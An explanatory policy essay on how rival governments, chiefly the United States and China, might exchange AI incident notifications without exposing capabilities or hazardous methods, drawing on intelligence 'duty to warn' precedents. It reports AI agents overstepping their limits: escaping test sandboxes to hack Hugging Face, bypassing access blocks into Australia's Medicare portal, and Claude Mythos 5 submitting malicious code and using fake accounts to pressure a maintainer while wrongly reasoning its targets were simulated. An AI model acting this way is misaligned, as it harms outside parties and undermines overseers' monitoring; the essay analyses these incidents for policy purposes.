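# Sharing AI incident information with rivals without revealing capabilities or hazards

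## The problem, and the channel agreed between the United States and China

An AI incident is an event in which the failure, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an artificial intelligence (AI) system endangers people or property and needs an urgent response. When an incident endangers people in another country, that country's government needs facts to protect them, such as which computers are at risk, what traces to look for and what to disconnect. The same facts can reveal how strong the sender's AI systems and defences are, or teach a dangerous method to anyone who reads them. The problem is worst between rivals, which are states that compete for military or technological advantage and may use what they learn against each other. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They have not said publicly what the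 messages should contain.

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, proposes a standard definition of an AI incident. It would cover theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can use to run it), autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failed biological safeguards, deception that gets around safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits and a significant loss of control. California's SB 53 already requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", and New York's RAISE Act sets a reporting window of about 72 hours. These laws make companies report to their own authorities but don't cover notifications, which are messages from one government to another that an AI incident has happened or is under way.

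An AI incident can cross a border without anyone intending it to. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating computers, can reach a server abroad as easily as a local one if it escapes the limits of a test. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June 2026 during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients.

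The Medicare case is hard to classify because a rule that counts only serious damage would probably exclude it, while a rule that counts any entry into a foreign government's computers would include it. Other cases are easier. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Hugging Face has users in many countries, so many governments have a reason to ask what happened.

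### Two harms that need different protection

Suppose a government tells a rival only that one of its AI systems may have entered computers in the rival's country. The rival can do almost nothing with this, because its technicians do not know which organisations to call, which dates to search in their logs or which software to take offline, and its security officials cannot tell whether the intrusion was an accident or an attack being passed off as one. If the government instead sends everything it has, including the full record of the system's actions, the technicians can start work within the hour. But the rival's intelligence service can also study what the system was able to do and how long the sender took to notice, and anyone who obtains the file can repeat the intrusion against a different target.

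The full report does two kinds of damage. One is capability disclosure, which means revealing, against a government's wishes, how strong its AI systems or defences are. This harm depends on who reads the report. The United States loses little if an American agency tells its Australian counterpart that its monitoring missed an agent for three weeks, but a military planner in a rival state would learn something about American defences from the same sentence. The sender can therefore limit the harm by choosing who reads the report or by writing a different version for each reader.

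The other is the spread of hazard information, knowledge that would help anyone who holds it cause harm. A working account of how to defeat a widely used safety filter is dangerous in a rival's hands, and also in an ally's if the ally stores it carelessly or forwards it to 300 companies. Choosing friendly readers does not solve this, because the risk of a leak depends much more on how many readers there are and how carefully they handle the material than on their loyalties. Controlling the content gives stronger protection. The sender can leave out the method, wait until a fix exists, or send the fix without the explanation.

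Officials who confuse the two may treat a dangerous method as an ordinary secret and give copies to everyone with the right clearance. They may also treat an embarrassing fact about their own monitoring as a public danger and withhold it from allies and victims who could have had it safely. Some facts carry both harms. A description of a software flaw that an AI agent found by itself can be used in an attack until someone repairs the flaw, and it is also evidence of how capable the agent is.

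### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The two governments had already met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, following a summit between Presidents Biden and Xi the previous November, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the meeting stalled and that both countries should pair senior officials with genuine technical experts in future. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports that the talks planned for September 2026 were to be the first on AI under the Trump administration.

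The two governments' return to talks on AI began with a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led on the subject for the American side, spoke then of a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He added that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead. Five days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*).

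The idea of an incident channel became public on 20 September, when Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how it would work. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out American export controls on chips and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. The mood was poor after three American agencies, on 8 September, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to extract the output of American models and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China called the accusation "groundless".

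The two governments reached agreement within the week, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government issued its own version on 26 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the short relevant passages from both. Each announces a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" according to the White House and "in November 2026" according to the Chinese government.

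The two texts also use different names for the subject. The American text uses "Super Intelligence (SI)", President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to use the American term. The difference may be only one of vocabulary, but it would become substantive if American officials took "SI incidents" to mean problems with the most advanced models while Chinese officials expected to hear about any AI system.

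On the same day, both governments said they would speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the one-page Chinese statement as "light on details". An accident with a military AI system could plausibly fall under either the AI channel or the military one.

Both texts omit most of what an official on duty would need to know. Berkowitz observed that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what kinds of notification each side would give. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Neither government has announced a deadline for sending or answering a notification. The EconoTimes article also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin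 of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

Chinese negotiators seem to have seen the same gaps. In early October, the commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US–China AI dialogue will discuss"), which cited a person involved in the talks on the Chinese side. This person said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up concrete questions in November. The account expected them to define a major risk first, arguing that they could not coordinate later if they meant different things by the term. They would then settle which incidents to report, how soon to report them, what information to share and what should happen if a government failed to report.

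Analysts disagree about how much a channel alone is worth. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it requires only an acknowledgement of shared vulnerabilities, not strategic trust, and that named contacts and agreed procedures would help to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Earlier lines have a discouraging record. In 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Lim and Kok also note that the plan gives private companies no role. This omission looks more serious, because a model's developer will usually hold the logs, and a government cannot share information that the company has not given it.

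### What November added

Bessent gave a few more details in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the United States expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Bessent described the channel as a direct way to alert the other side to serious incidents. In EconoTimes's fuller paraphrase, either government could swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving *its* SI models. On that wording, each country reports on its own systems. The arrangement would not cover a case in which American officials spot a Chinese model misbehaving, and it might not cover one in which criminals misuse a model that anybody can download. China's public summary did not list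 the areas of work that Bessent named.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which carries the state news agency Xinhua's account, reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. It mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report that doesn't mention incident alerts either. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, which neither the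 Reuters nor the Xinhua account confirms.

It is unconfirmed whether the dialogue met in November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US–China AI dialogue should discuss next") still described the session as due that month. By early December, neither government was known to have reported a session or published terms for the channel, though the delegations may have met in private. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. For now, the two governments have agreed that a channel should exist, but an official with an incident to report would have no public rules for using it.

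### The port case

In an invented example, a developer in Country A is running an internal test of an AI agent. The agent reaches the internet and enters the systems of a port operator in Country B, a rival of A, through a software flaw unknown to the software's vendor. Monitoring in Country A detects the intrusion after nine days, by which time it has affected 40 machines.

The officials in this invented case have to make their decisions in a rough order, because each one limits the next. They first work out what a report would reveal to B about A's models and monitoring, since they need this to judge what A would lose by warning B. Then they decide whether to warn B, and check what secrecy and export law allows them to send. They can draft the warning only after these steps, and it must not reveal how A learned of the intrusion or include any method that a reader could reuse.

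A must decide separately when to disclose the flaw, because the vendor has no fix and every other customer stays exposed while officials in B read about it. Once A has a detection tool or a repair, it might send that instead of an explanation. It must also decide how much detail to give each recipient in B and whether to send the message directly or through a neutral body. Finally, A must decide what evidence to offer officials in B, who will be hearing from a rival that its software spent nine days inside one of their ports by accident.

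## Working out what an incident report would reveal

Incident reports tend to have the same fields: the system involved, what it did, how someone noticed and how long that took, how the operator contained it, what damage followed and how the operator fixed the problem. A skilled reader can work out a good deal from these about how strong the sender's AI is and how good the sender's defences are, even though no field covers either directly.

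The reaction to the Hugging Face hack gives a fair idea of what such readers look for. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) list questions the incident left open, including how hard it was for the agents to escape their sandbox (a computing environment cut off from the internet), how much the models differed from the ones OpenAI offers the public, how long the company took to notice and respond, and whether anything similar had happened before. Arnold and Llerena want policymakers and the public to have the answers, but a foreign intelligence service would ask much the same questions.

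### What a reader can infer from each field

Naming the system involved shows rivals whether the sender has a system that outsiders have not seen. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that an internal research prototype led the attack alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. Rivals therefore learned of a capable model that they could not test. OpenAI also disclosed that some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than its external products allow and ran without the usual safeguards. A careful reader would attribute part of the agents' success to those conditions.

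The system's actions are usually the best evidence of its capability, because they happened on real computers and not in a benchmark. Government agencies draw conclusions from such accounts quickly. Three days after OpenAI took responsibility, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a signals intelligence agency, published a notice describing the test as a demonstration of advanced AI-enabled hacking techniques. But a single success doesn't show how often the system fails, so the incident report for an agent that breaks in once in a thousand attempts can be the same as for one that breaks in every time.

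The fields on detection describe the sender's monitoring. According to Forlini, the main attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An internal OpenAI tool raised an alert on 19 July, and staff found evidence on 20 July that their own agents were responsible. These dates show that hundreds of agents could attack another company for days without OpenAI noticing. Details of the alert would be even more sensitive, because an intruder could use them to learn what the monitoring looks for and avoid it. OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring, so the dates may no longer show how quickly it would notice an attack.

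A reader learns from the containment field how much control the operator had. Suppose a ministry reports that it needed three days to suspend a faulty agent because its payroll depended on the same system. A rival would learn that the ministry relies on AI for its payroll and has no quick substitute. A damage report can also expose the victim, since a list of affected machines is a partial map of the victim's network.

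A description of a fix shows where the weakness was, and anyone who has not installed the fix is still exposed. New precautions can also hint at new capabilities. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a paper on unofficial talks between private citizens of rival countries, gives the example of a developer that starts testing for a particular dangerous ability. Others may take this as a sign that its models could have that ability, and may read a sudden increase in safety measures the same way. A rival might act on either inference even if it is wrong.

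### How harmless facts combine

Facts that reveal little separately can reveal more together, even when different organisations publish them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in July 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI's security team saw data leaving a testing system through Tor, an anonymity network, on 28 July. Staff then reviewed 122 runs of one hacking exercise and found that agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of them. They counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most severe case AISI (2026) describes, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

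Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. If those 43 runs are among the 122 that AISI reviewed, a reader can work out by subtraction that all the other models together misbehaved in one run out of 79, compared with about one in five for Mythos 5. A reader needs only four published numbers to make what looks like a precise comparison between one American company's model and its competitors.

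A rival could also read too much into the subtraction, because the other models may have had very few runs each. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulation and found similar problems in models from several developers, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. A rival that relied on the subtraction alone could wrongly conclude that its own models were safe.

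An outsider could draw firmer conclusions about the institute's own security. AISI had given the agents internet access, its standard practice at the time, and had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Suspicious network traffic prompted the review, so AISI's staff were probably not watching every agent's actions in real time. These conclusions apply to the summer of 2026. AISI has since stopped giving agents internet access as standard and has strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring.

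A more lasting warning comes from the research that followed, in which Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They warn that such false justifications could make models harder to monitor. An adversary could exploit that weakness, but every laboratory that monitors its agents also needs to know about it, including those in rival countries.

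Outsiders can make this kind of inference even when a company discloses nothing. In a case that OpenAI had not disclosed, its agents posted on a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. That volume made the activity hard to miss. The researchers then rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026).

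### The Medicare notification

The entry into Australia's Medicare statistics service is the most useful of these cases for an official drafting a warning, because the private message to the victim later became public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events, largely from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister released in November.

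On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and then turned to the Medicare portal. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the agent reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks. OpenAI's security team had documented the episode by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

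An outsider could conclude from these facts that the agent could break into a government server during ordinary research, without being assigned to hack anything. OpenAI seems to have missed the intrusion at the time and found it nearly eight weeks later by searching old records. The company therefore keeps enough records to search billions of runs, which gives a rough idea of the scale of its training and testing. The four weeks between the internal record and the email suggest that OpenAI had no fast procedure for warning a foreign government.

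The email told Services Australia in general terms how the model had got in, and disclosed that it had read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI told the public less. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reported on 24 September that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had accused the agent of writing files to an internal server, and that OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. Telling the victim more than the public was sensible, but the Australian broadcaster ABC later obtained the email, and a government that writes to a rival should expect its message to leak too.

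The documents also let anyone estimate how quickly the Australian government reacts to an emailed warning. OpenAI's email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day, and they took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. A state that receives a notification therefore has its own reasons to be careful about what it sends back.

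### What remains to protect after publication

Once a company has published a fact, its government gains almost nothing by keeping it from a rival. An official can start by listing what is already public and clearing those items for sending. A rival that suspected the company of exaggerating would still learn something from an official message, because it would have less reason to doubt the government's confirmation. That added disclosure is usually minor compared with the benefit of a usable warning.

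A long public report can still leave out a lot. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident ran to 37 pages but, as Forlini points out, did not include the prompt given to the agents or any code. Hugging Face published specific lines of code and evidence from its systems. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, received about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning and published a 91-page analysis. The prompt and the full transcripts would probably help a rival's engineers more than anything in the reports, while a defender could do without most of that material.

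How much becomes public depends largely on the company. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, is voluntary. Arnold and Llerena argue that state laws in California, New York and Illinois may not have covered the Hugging Face incident. Three of the laws' four categories require actual harm, and a report that falls under them needs little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena would prefer companies to report incidents that are unexpected, suggest advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or reveal a security failure. Regulators need this information, but it is also what a government would least want a rival to have.

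### How disclosure harms the sender

Guest and Williams describe several ways that revealing AI capabilities can hurt a country. If rivals know that it is strong in AI-enabled cyber defence, they can invest in more sophisticated attacks or compete in some other field. If they learn that the AI in its power stations or ports is fragile, they know what to target. They may also act more boldly once they are less uncertain about what the country can do. Rivals who cannot tell how good its AI is may hold back partly because they fear the worst, and an incident report that shows ordinary abilities would weaken that deterrent.

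Guest and Williams support these points with argument rather than measurement, and they were writing about unofficial dialogues, where participants can choose a safer topic. An official with an incident to report has less choice. Guest and Williams also accept that governments sometimes disclose strategic capabilities on purpose, and that this has at times made relations more stable.

Arms control has a related difficulty. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it threatens either side's security. If proving compliance would expose too much, the two sides can't reach an agreement, and they keep arming even when both would be better off with fewer weapons.

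A single incident warning requires much less disclosure than an arms treaty, because the recipient only needs enough information to protect itself. A promise to report every serious incident is harder to verify, because the recipient would have to look for incidents the sender had concealed, which would probably require access to the sender's logs or laboratories. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning suggests that two rivals might be able to exchange warnings even if a verified duty to report were impossible.

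### Whether disclosure makes a race more dangerous

Information about a rival's progress may also change how carefully each country develops AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build a powerful AI first. Each team chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. In the model, disaster is more likely when the teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader that knows a reckless competitor is close behind can take only the precautions its small lead allows.

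Emery-Xu, Park and Trager reach a narrower conclusion in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). As Guest and Williams summarise it, disclosure raises the danger only when a small lead in performance greatly improves a competitor's chance of finishing first. The disagreement therefore matters most in races where a small lead barely improves that chance. Nobody knows whether AI development is such a race. Both models also make strong assumptions, such as treating each developer as a single actor that maximises its expected benefit.

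A report's effect would also depend on what the rival already believed. Guest and Williams suspect that governments tend to overestimate rivals, because security agencies often assume the worst, and an accurate report could then slow a race. But ChatGPT seems to have surprised many governments, so they sometimes underestimate rivals too, and correcting an underestimate could speed up a race. Guest and Williams consider the direct security harms a firmer reason for caution than the effect on racing, and this seems right for incident reports as well.

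### The objection that any technical exchange helps the rival

Critics of cooperation can argue that almost any technical exchange about AI safety will strengthen the other side. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it follow American values or Chinese Communist Party ideology equally well. A test that measures hacking ability can also help train that ability. Even purely protective technology may encourage a rival to take more risks. American officials decided against giving Pakistan permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorised nuclear launches, partly because they feared Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness.

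An incident warning can leave out the sender's techniques. The recipient can search its logs and disconnect machines without learning how the sender trains or tests its agents. This is a stronger argument for sharing warnings than the claim that China's researchers will discover most of the same techniques anyway. RAND's commentary accepts that claim but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. The United States shared permissive action link technology with the Soviet Union because a safer rival made Americans safer too.

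RAND's commentary itself lists incident reporting among the safer subjects for talks with China, but this refers to lessons from running national reporting schemes, not the contents of a live report. The objection remains serious for the fix field, because explaining how a developer brought an agent back under control could also teach a rival how to build a more useful agent. Guest and Williams see less risk in methods such as anomaly detection, which flags unusual behaviour and does little to make a model more capable. Even there, the details may reveal something about the system the method protects.

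### The port case, field by field

In the invented port case, B needs to know when the intrusion began and whether it is over, but not when A noticed it. If A gives both the start date and the date it noticed, B learns that A's monitoring missed the agent for nine days. B can then use the number of affected machines, 40, to estimate how fast the agent spread. The table applies the same reasoning to each field of A's draft report.

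| Field | What A could report (invented) | How it helps B | What B's analysts could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System involved | An AI agent in an internal test | B knows to look for the traces of an automated intruder | A may have an unreleased agent that can break into foreign systems |
| What it did | Entered the port operator's systems through a flaw unknown to the vendor | B knows which software to isolate | The agent may be able to find new flaws, and this one may work against other customers |
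| How A found it | Monitoring in Country A | B can judge how complete A's account is | What A monitors, and what an intruder would have to avoid |
| Time to detection | Nine days | Little, if B already has the date of entry | A can lose track of an active agent for more than a week |
| Containment | When and how the developer stopped the agent | B knows whether the intrusion is continuing | How firmly A controls its agents, and whether other services in A depend on them |
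| Damage | 40 affected machines | B knows which machines to check or rebuild | How quickly the agent spread, and how much A's records show of the port's network |
| Fix | None from the vendor yet | B knows it must disconnect or restrict the software | A knows a way into other organisations that use the same software |

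## Deciding whether to warn a rival

Once officials in the invented port case know what a report would reveal, they must decide whether a warning is worth revealing that information. American intelligence agencies make a similar decision when they learn of a planned attack abroad. A written rule, the duty to warn, requires them to alert the intended victims of specific threats to life unless a waiver applies. They have warned Russia and Iran under this rule, so some public evidence exists of what they sent and what happened next.

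### How the American rule works

James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence and head of the American intelligence agencies, put the duty to warn in writing in July 2015 as Intelligence Community Directive 191. The agencies were already sharing warnings before then, and according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2024), they put more emphasis on it after al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998, killing mostly Kenyans. The directive was still on the list kept by the Director's office, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, in April 2026.

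The duty to warn begins when an agency obtains credible and specific information that someone is about to intentionally kill, seriously injure or kidnap a person or group. The target can also be an institution, a business or a building. The duty covers foreigners as well as Americans, as Steven Aftergood noted in Secrecy News' *Intelligence Agencies Have a "Duty to Warn" Endangered Persons* (2015).

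The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, interprets these conditions broadly in its instructions. According to Just Security's *Duty to Warn*, the NSA treats information as specific if it suggests a possible target, time period or area, and as credible if it is accurate in general terms. An attack may count as "impending" even if it is months away. Other agencies may use different definitions.

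The agency then checks whether it has grounds for a waiver. Techdirt's *James Clapper Says Intelligence Community Has 'Duty To Warn' Endangered People* (2015) reproduces all six grounds. An agency may stay silent if the victim already knows of the specific threat, or if there is no reasonable way to deliver a warning. It may also stay silent if the victim is in danger only because they are taking part in an armed conflict, or if it reasonably believes that the victim is a terrorist, an assassin, a drug trafficker or someone involved in violent crime. To protect secrets, it may also stay silent if any attempt to warn would "unduly endanger" American personnel, operations, or sources and methods (the people, devices and techniques by which it learned of the threat), or those of a foreign partner that supplied the information.

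The intelligence agencies decide for themselves whether to use a waiver. They can refer disagreements to the Director, according to provisions cited in *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. Central Intelligence Agency*, a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. If no waiver applies and it is unclear whether a threat meets the threshold, they should warn.

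An agency can warn the victim directly or warn whoever is responsible for the victim's safety, which may be a hostile government. In 2019, the CIA reportedly told Norway's security service about a Saudi threat to Iyad El-Baghdadi, a critic of the Saudi government living in Oslo. Norwegian police then took him to a secure location. *Duty to Warn* (2018), the Department of Homeland Security's procedure, includes a step for producing a tearline, a version of the warning that gives the substance without the sources.

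The agency may deliver a warning anonymously only if no other method would protect its people, sources and operations. In 1995, a CIA team in northern Iraq posed as State Department staff to tell an American missionary that Iran's Revolutionary Guards planned to kill him. Techdirt quotes one officer's recollection that the missionary asked for something more specific.

### A policy with little law behind it

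Aftergood found no statute or court decision that would compel the intelligence agencies to give these warnings, though Human Rights Watch (2020) describes their duty to warn as part of US law. American therapists have a comparable duty to warn people whom a patient threatens, but theirs comes from case law. The directive binds the agencies because it is an instruction from their head, but a later Director could presumably change it, and a victim who wasn't warned would struggle to enforce it in court.

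Congress has since supplemented the directive with a narrow requirement. The U.S. Code's *Requirements with Respect to Duty to Warn Former Senior Officials* requires an agency that warns an American inside the United States to tell the director of the FBI immediately. If the federal government is guarding that person, the agency must also tell the guards. The FBI must keep records of these notices. Congress was mainly concerned about Iranian plots against former senior officials. The provision doesn't require anyone to warn a foreigner or a foreign government.

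### What the United States told Russia and Iran

The clearest successes were US tips to Russia about terrorist attacks planned in St Petersburg. President Vladimir Putin thanked the United States for information that helped Russia disrupt attacks there in 2017 and 2019, according to a Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal. The tips evidently contained enough detail for Russian security services to act on. Putin's thanks are better evidence that the tips helped than an American claim would be, although Russian investigators might have found the plotters without the tips.

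The warning to Iran did not prevent an attack. On 3 January 2024, two suicide bombings killed at least 95 people in Kerman at a ceremony for Qasem Soleimani, an Iranian general whom the United States had killed four years earlier. Iran International reports that American officials had warned Iran more than a week before, although the two countries have no diplomatic relations. One US official described the message only as a warning of "a terrorist threat within Iranian borders", which would have been of little help to the police in Kerman. According to Israel National News, other officials told the Wall Street Journal that the warning was specific about the location and early enough to be useful.

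Those officials had a reason to make the warning sound helpful. Iran denied the Journal's story through a state media report that cited unnamed sources, according to the Iran Times (2024). The American accounts leave out how the United States learned of the plot and how it got the warning to Tehran.

More is known about the US warning to Russia before gunmen attacked Crocus City Hall, a concert venue outside Moscow, on 22 March 2024. On 6 March, the CIA's Moscow station told Russian officials about a plot by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, according to *Why Russia’s Vast Security Services Fell Short on Deadly Attack* (2024). American officials later told the Washington Post that the United States had also named Crocus City Hall as a potential target and shared information about a planned attack on a synagogue.

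The American embassy published a much less detailed alert the next day. According to DW, the embassy warned that extremists had "imminent plans" to attack crowded events in Moscow, such as concerts, and told Americans to stay away from them for 48 hours. The alert did not name the group or the hall. The United States could therefore protect its own citizens without publishing everything it had given the Russian government.

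Russia seems to have taken the message seriously at first. Its security service, the FSB, announced on 7 March that it had stopped an Islamic State attack on a Moscow synagogue. A 15-year-old who worked in the concert hall's coat check said that staff had received instructions on what to do in a terrorist attack and that security checks had become stricter. But no attack came within the 48 hours. On 19 March, Putin called Western warnings "outright blackmail". Three days later, the gunmen killed 144 people, and specialised police took more than an hour to arrive. Some American officials speculated that the Russian services had relaxed when nothing happened in the first few days. The warning named the right venue but was imprecise about the timing, according to *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack*.

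Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, said the American information was too general to identify the attackers. This does not contradict the American account, since a warning can name the target without identifying the attackers. It is unclear whether American officials withheld the gunmen's names or never had them. The White House confirmed on the record that it had shared information under the duty to warn (The Week, 2024), but the claim that the warning named the hall comes from anonymous officials.

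### What these warnings achieved

Governments can warn each other without trusting each other. The United States was arming Ukraine against Russia when it warned the Russians of a possible attack in Moscow, and White House spokesman John Kirby said afterwards that the warning did not mean the two countries would start providing each other with security assistance. American officials named the target, which they rarely do for an adversary because it can expose an informant or a method of surveillance. They had an additional reason to warn Russia because the attack might also have killed Americans.

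The warnings probably saved lives in St Petersburg and possibly at the synagogue, but they didn't prevent the attacks in Kerman and at Crocus City Hall. Nobody outside government can calculate a success rate, because the total number of warnings is secret. The public also doesn't know how often American agencies learned of a threat to a rival's citizens and said nothing.

A recipient can fail to act for reasons other than hostility. In 2011, the FSB warned the United States that Tamerlan Tsarnaev, a US resident, followed extremist groups. American officials concluded that he was not a threat, and in 2013 he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three people. A US government review later found that officials had not followed up adequately on the warning. Distrust makes such failures more likely, but a rival may still act on a warning even if its leaders insult the people who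 sent it. Putin expressed his contempt publicly almost two weeks after the FSB had apparently acted on part of the message.

### Why outsiders can't check a waiver

The murder of Jamal Khashoggi shows how hard it is to find out why an agency stayed silent, or whether it had any warning to give. Saudi agents killed Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist living in the United States, inside the Saudi consulate in Istanbul on 2 October 2018. The Washington Post soon reported that American intelligence had intercepted Saudi officials discussing a plan to capture him. The State Department said the United States had no advance knowledge of his disappearance.

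People disagreed about whether the duty to warn applied even if the report was right. A former senior intelligence official told the Post that a planned capture could have looked like an arrest and would not have triggered the duty. Ryan Goodman replied in Just Security's *Did the U.S. Fail Its “Duty to Warn” Jamal Khashoggi* that forcing Khashoggi to return to Saudi Arabia would be kidnapping, which triggers the duty even if nobody plans to injure the victim. Goodman's reading fits the directive better because the directive lists kidnapping separately from killing and serious injury.

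The Knight First Amendment Institute and the Committee to Protect Journalists sued for records that would show whether the agencies had followed their own rule. According to the Knight Institute's *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"*, the two groups received about 20 documents on the general policy. The CIA blacked out much of its regulation, and the State Department withheld what was presumably its explanation of when officials could waive the duty. The CIA, the FBI, the NSA and the Director's office refused to confirm or deny that they had records about warning Khashoggi.

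In *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. CIA* (2021), the D.C. Circuit upheld the agencies' refusal to say whether they had such records. The judges accepted that admitting to records would suggest that the agencies had been watching the plotters, while denying that they existed would expose a gap in American intelligence. The agencies also couldn't admit to records in some cases and refuse to answer in others, because people would soon realise that a refusal meant there were none.

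The Columbia Journalism Review objected that any warning already tells the victim that intelligence exists, so the law can't treat this fact as too dangerous to reveal. The objection has some force, but a private warning reaches far fewer people than a public record. Under the court's position, outsiders can't tell whether an agency properly waived the duty to warn or ignored it, which is a serious problem. Officials with access to secret files may be able to check, because the directive requires agencies to record how they gave a warning and what it contained.

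A promise to report AI incidents is already hard for a rival to verify, and it would have the same weakness. The sender would need to record its decisions not to warn so that at least its own inspectors could review them.

### What carries over to AI incidents

The American rule is designed for an agency that learns of someone else's plot. In an AI incident, the sender may have caused the danger itself, which strengthens the moral case for a warning and can make the warning easier to write. The CIA could only estimate when the attack in Moscow would happen, but a developer may know from its logs exactly when an agent entered a network and which machines it touched. Sending those facts need not endanger an informant.

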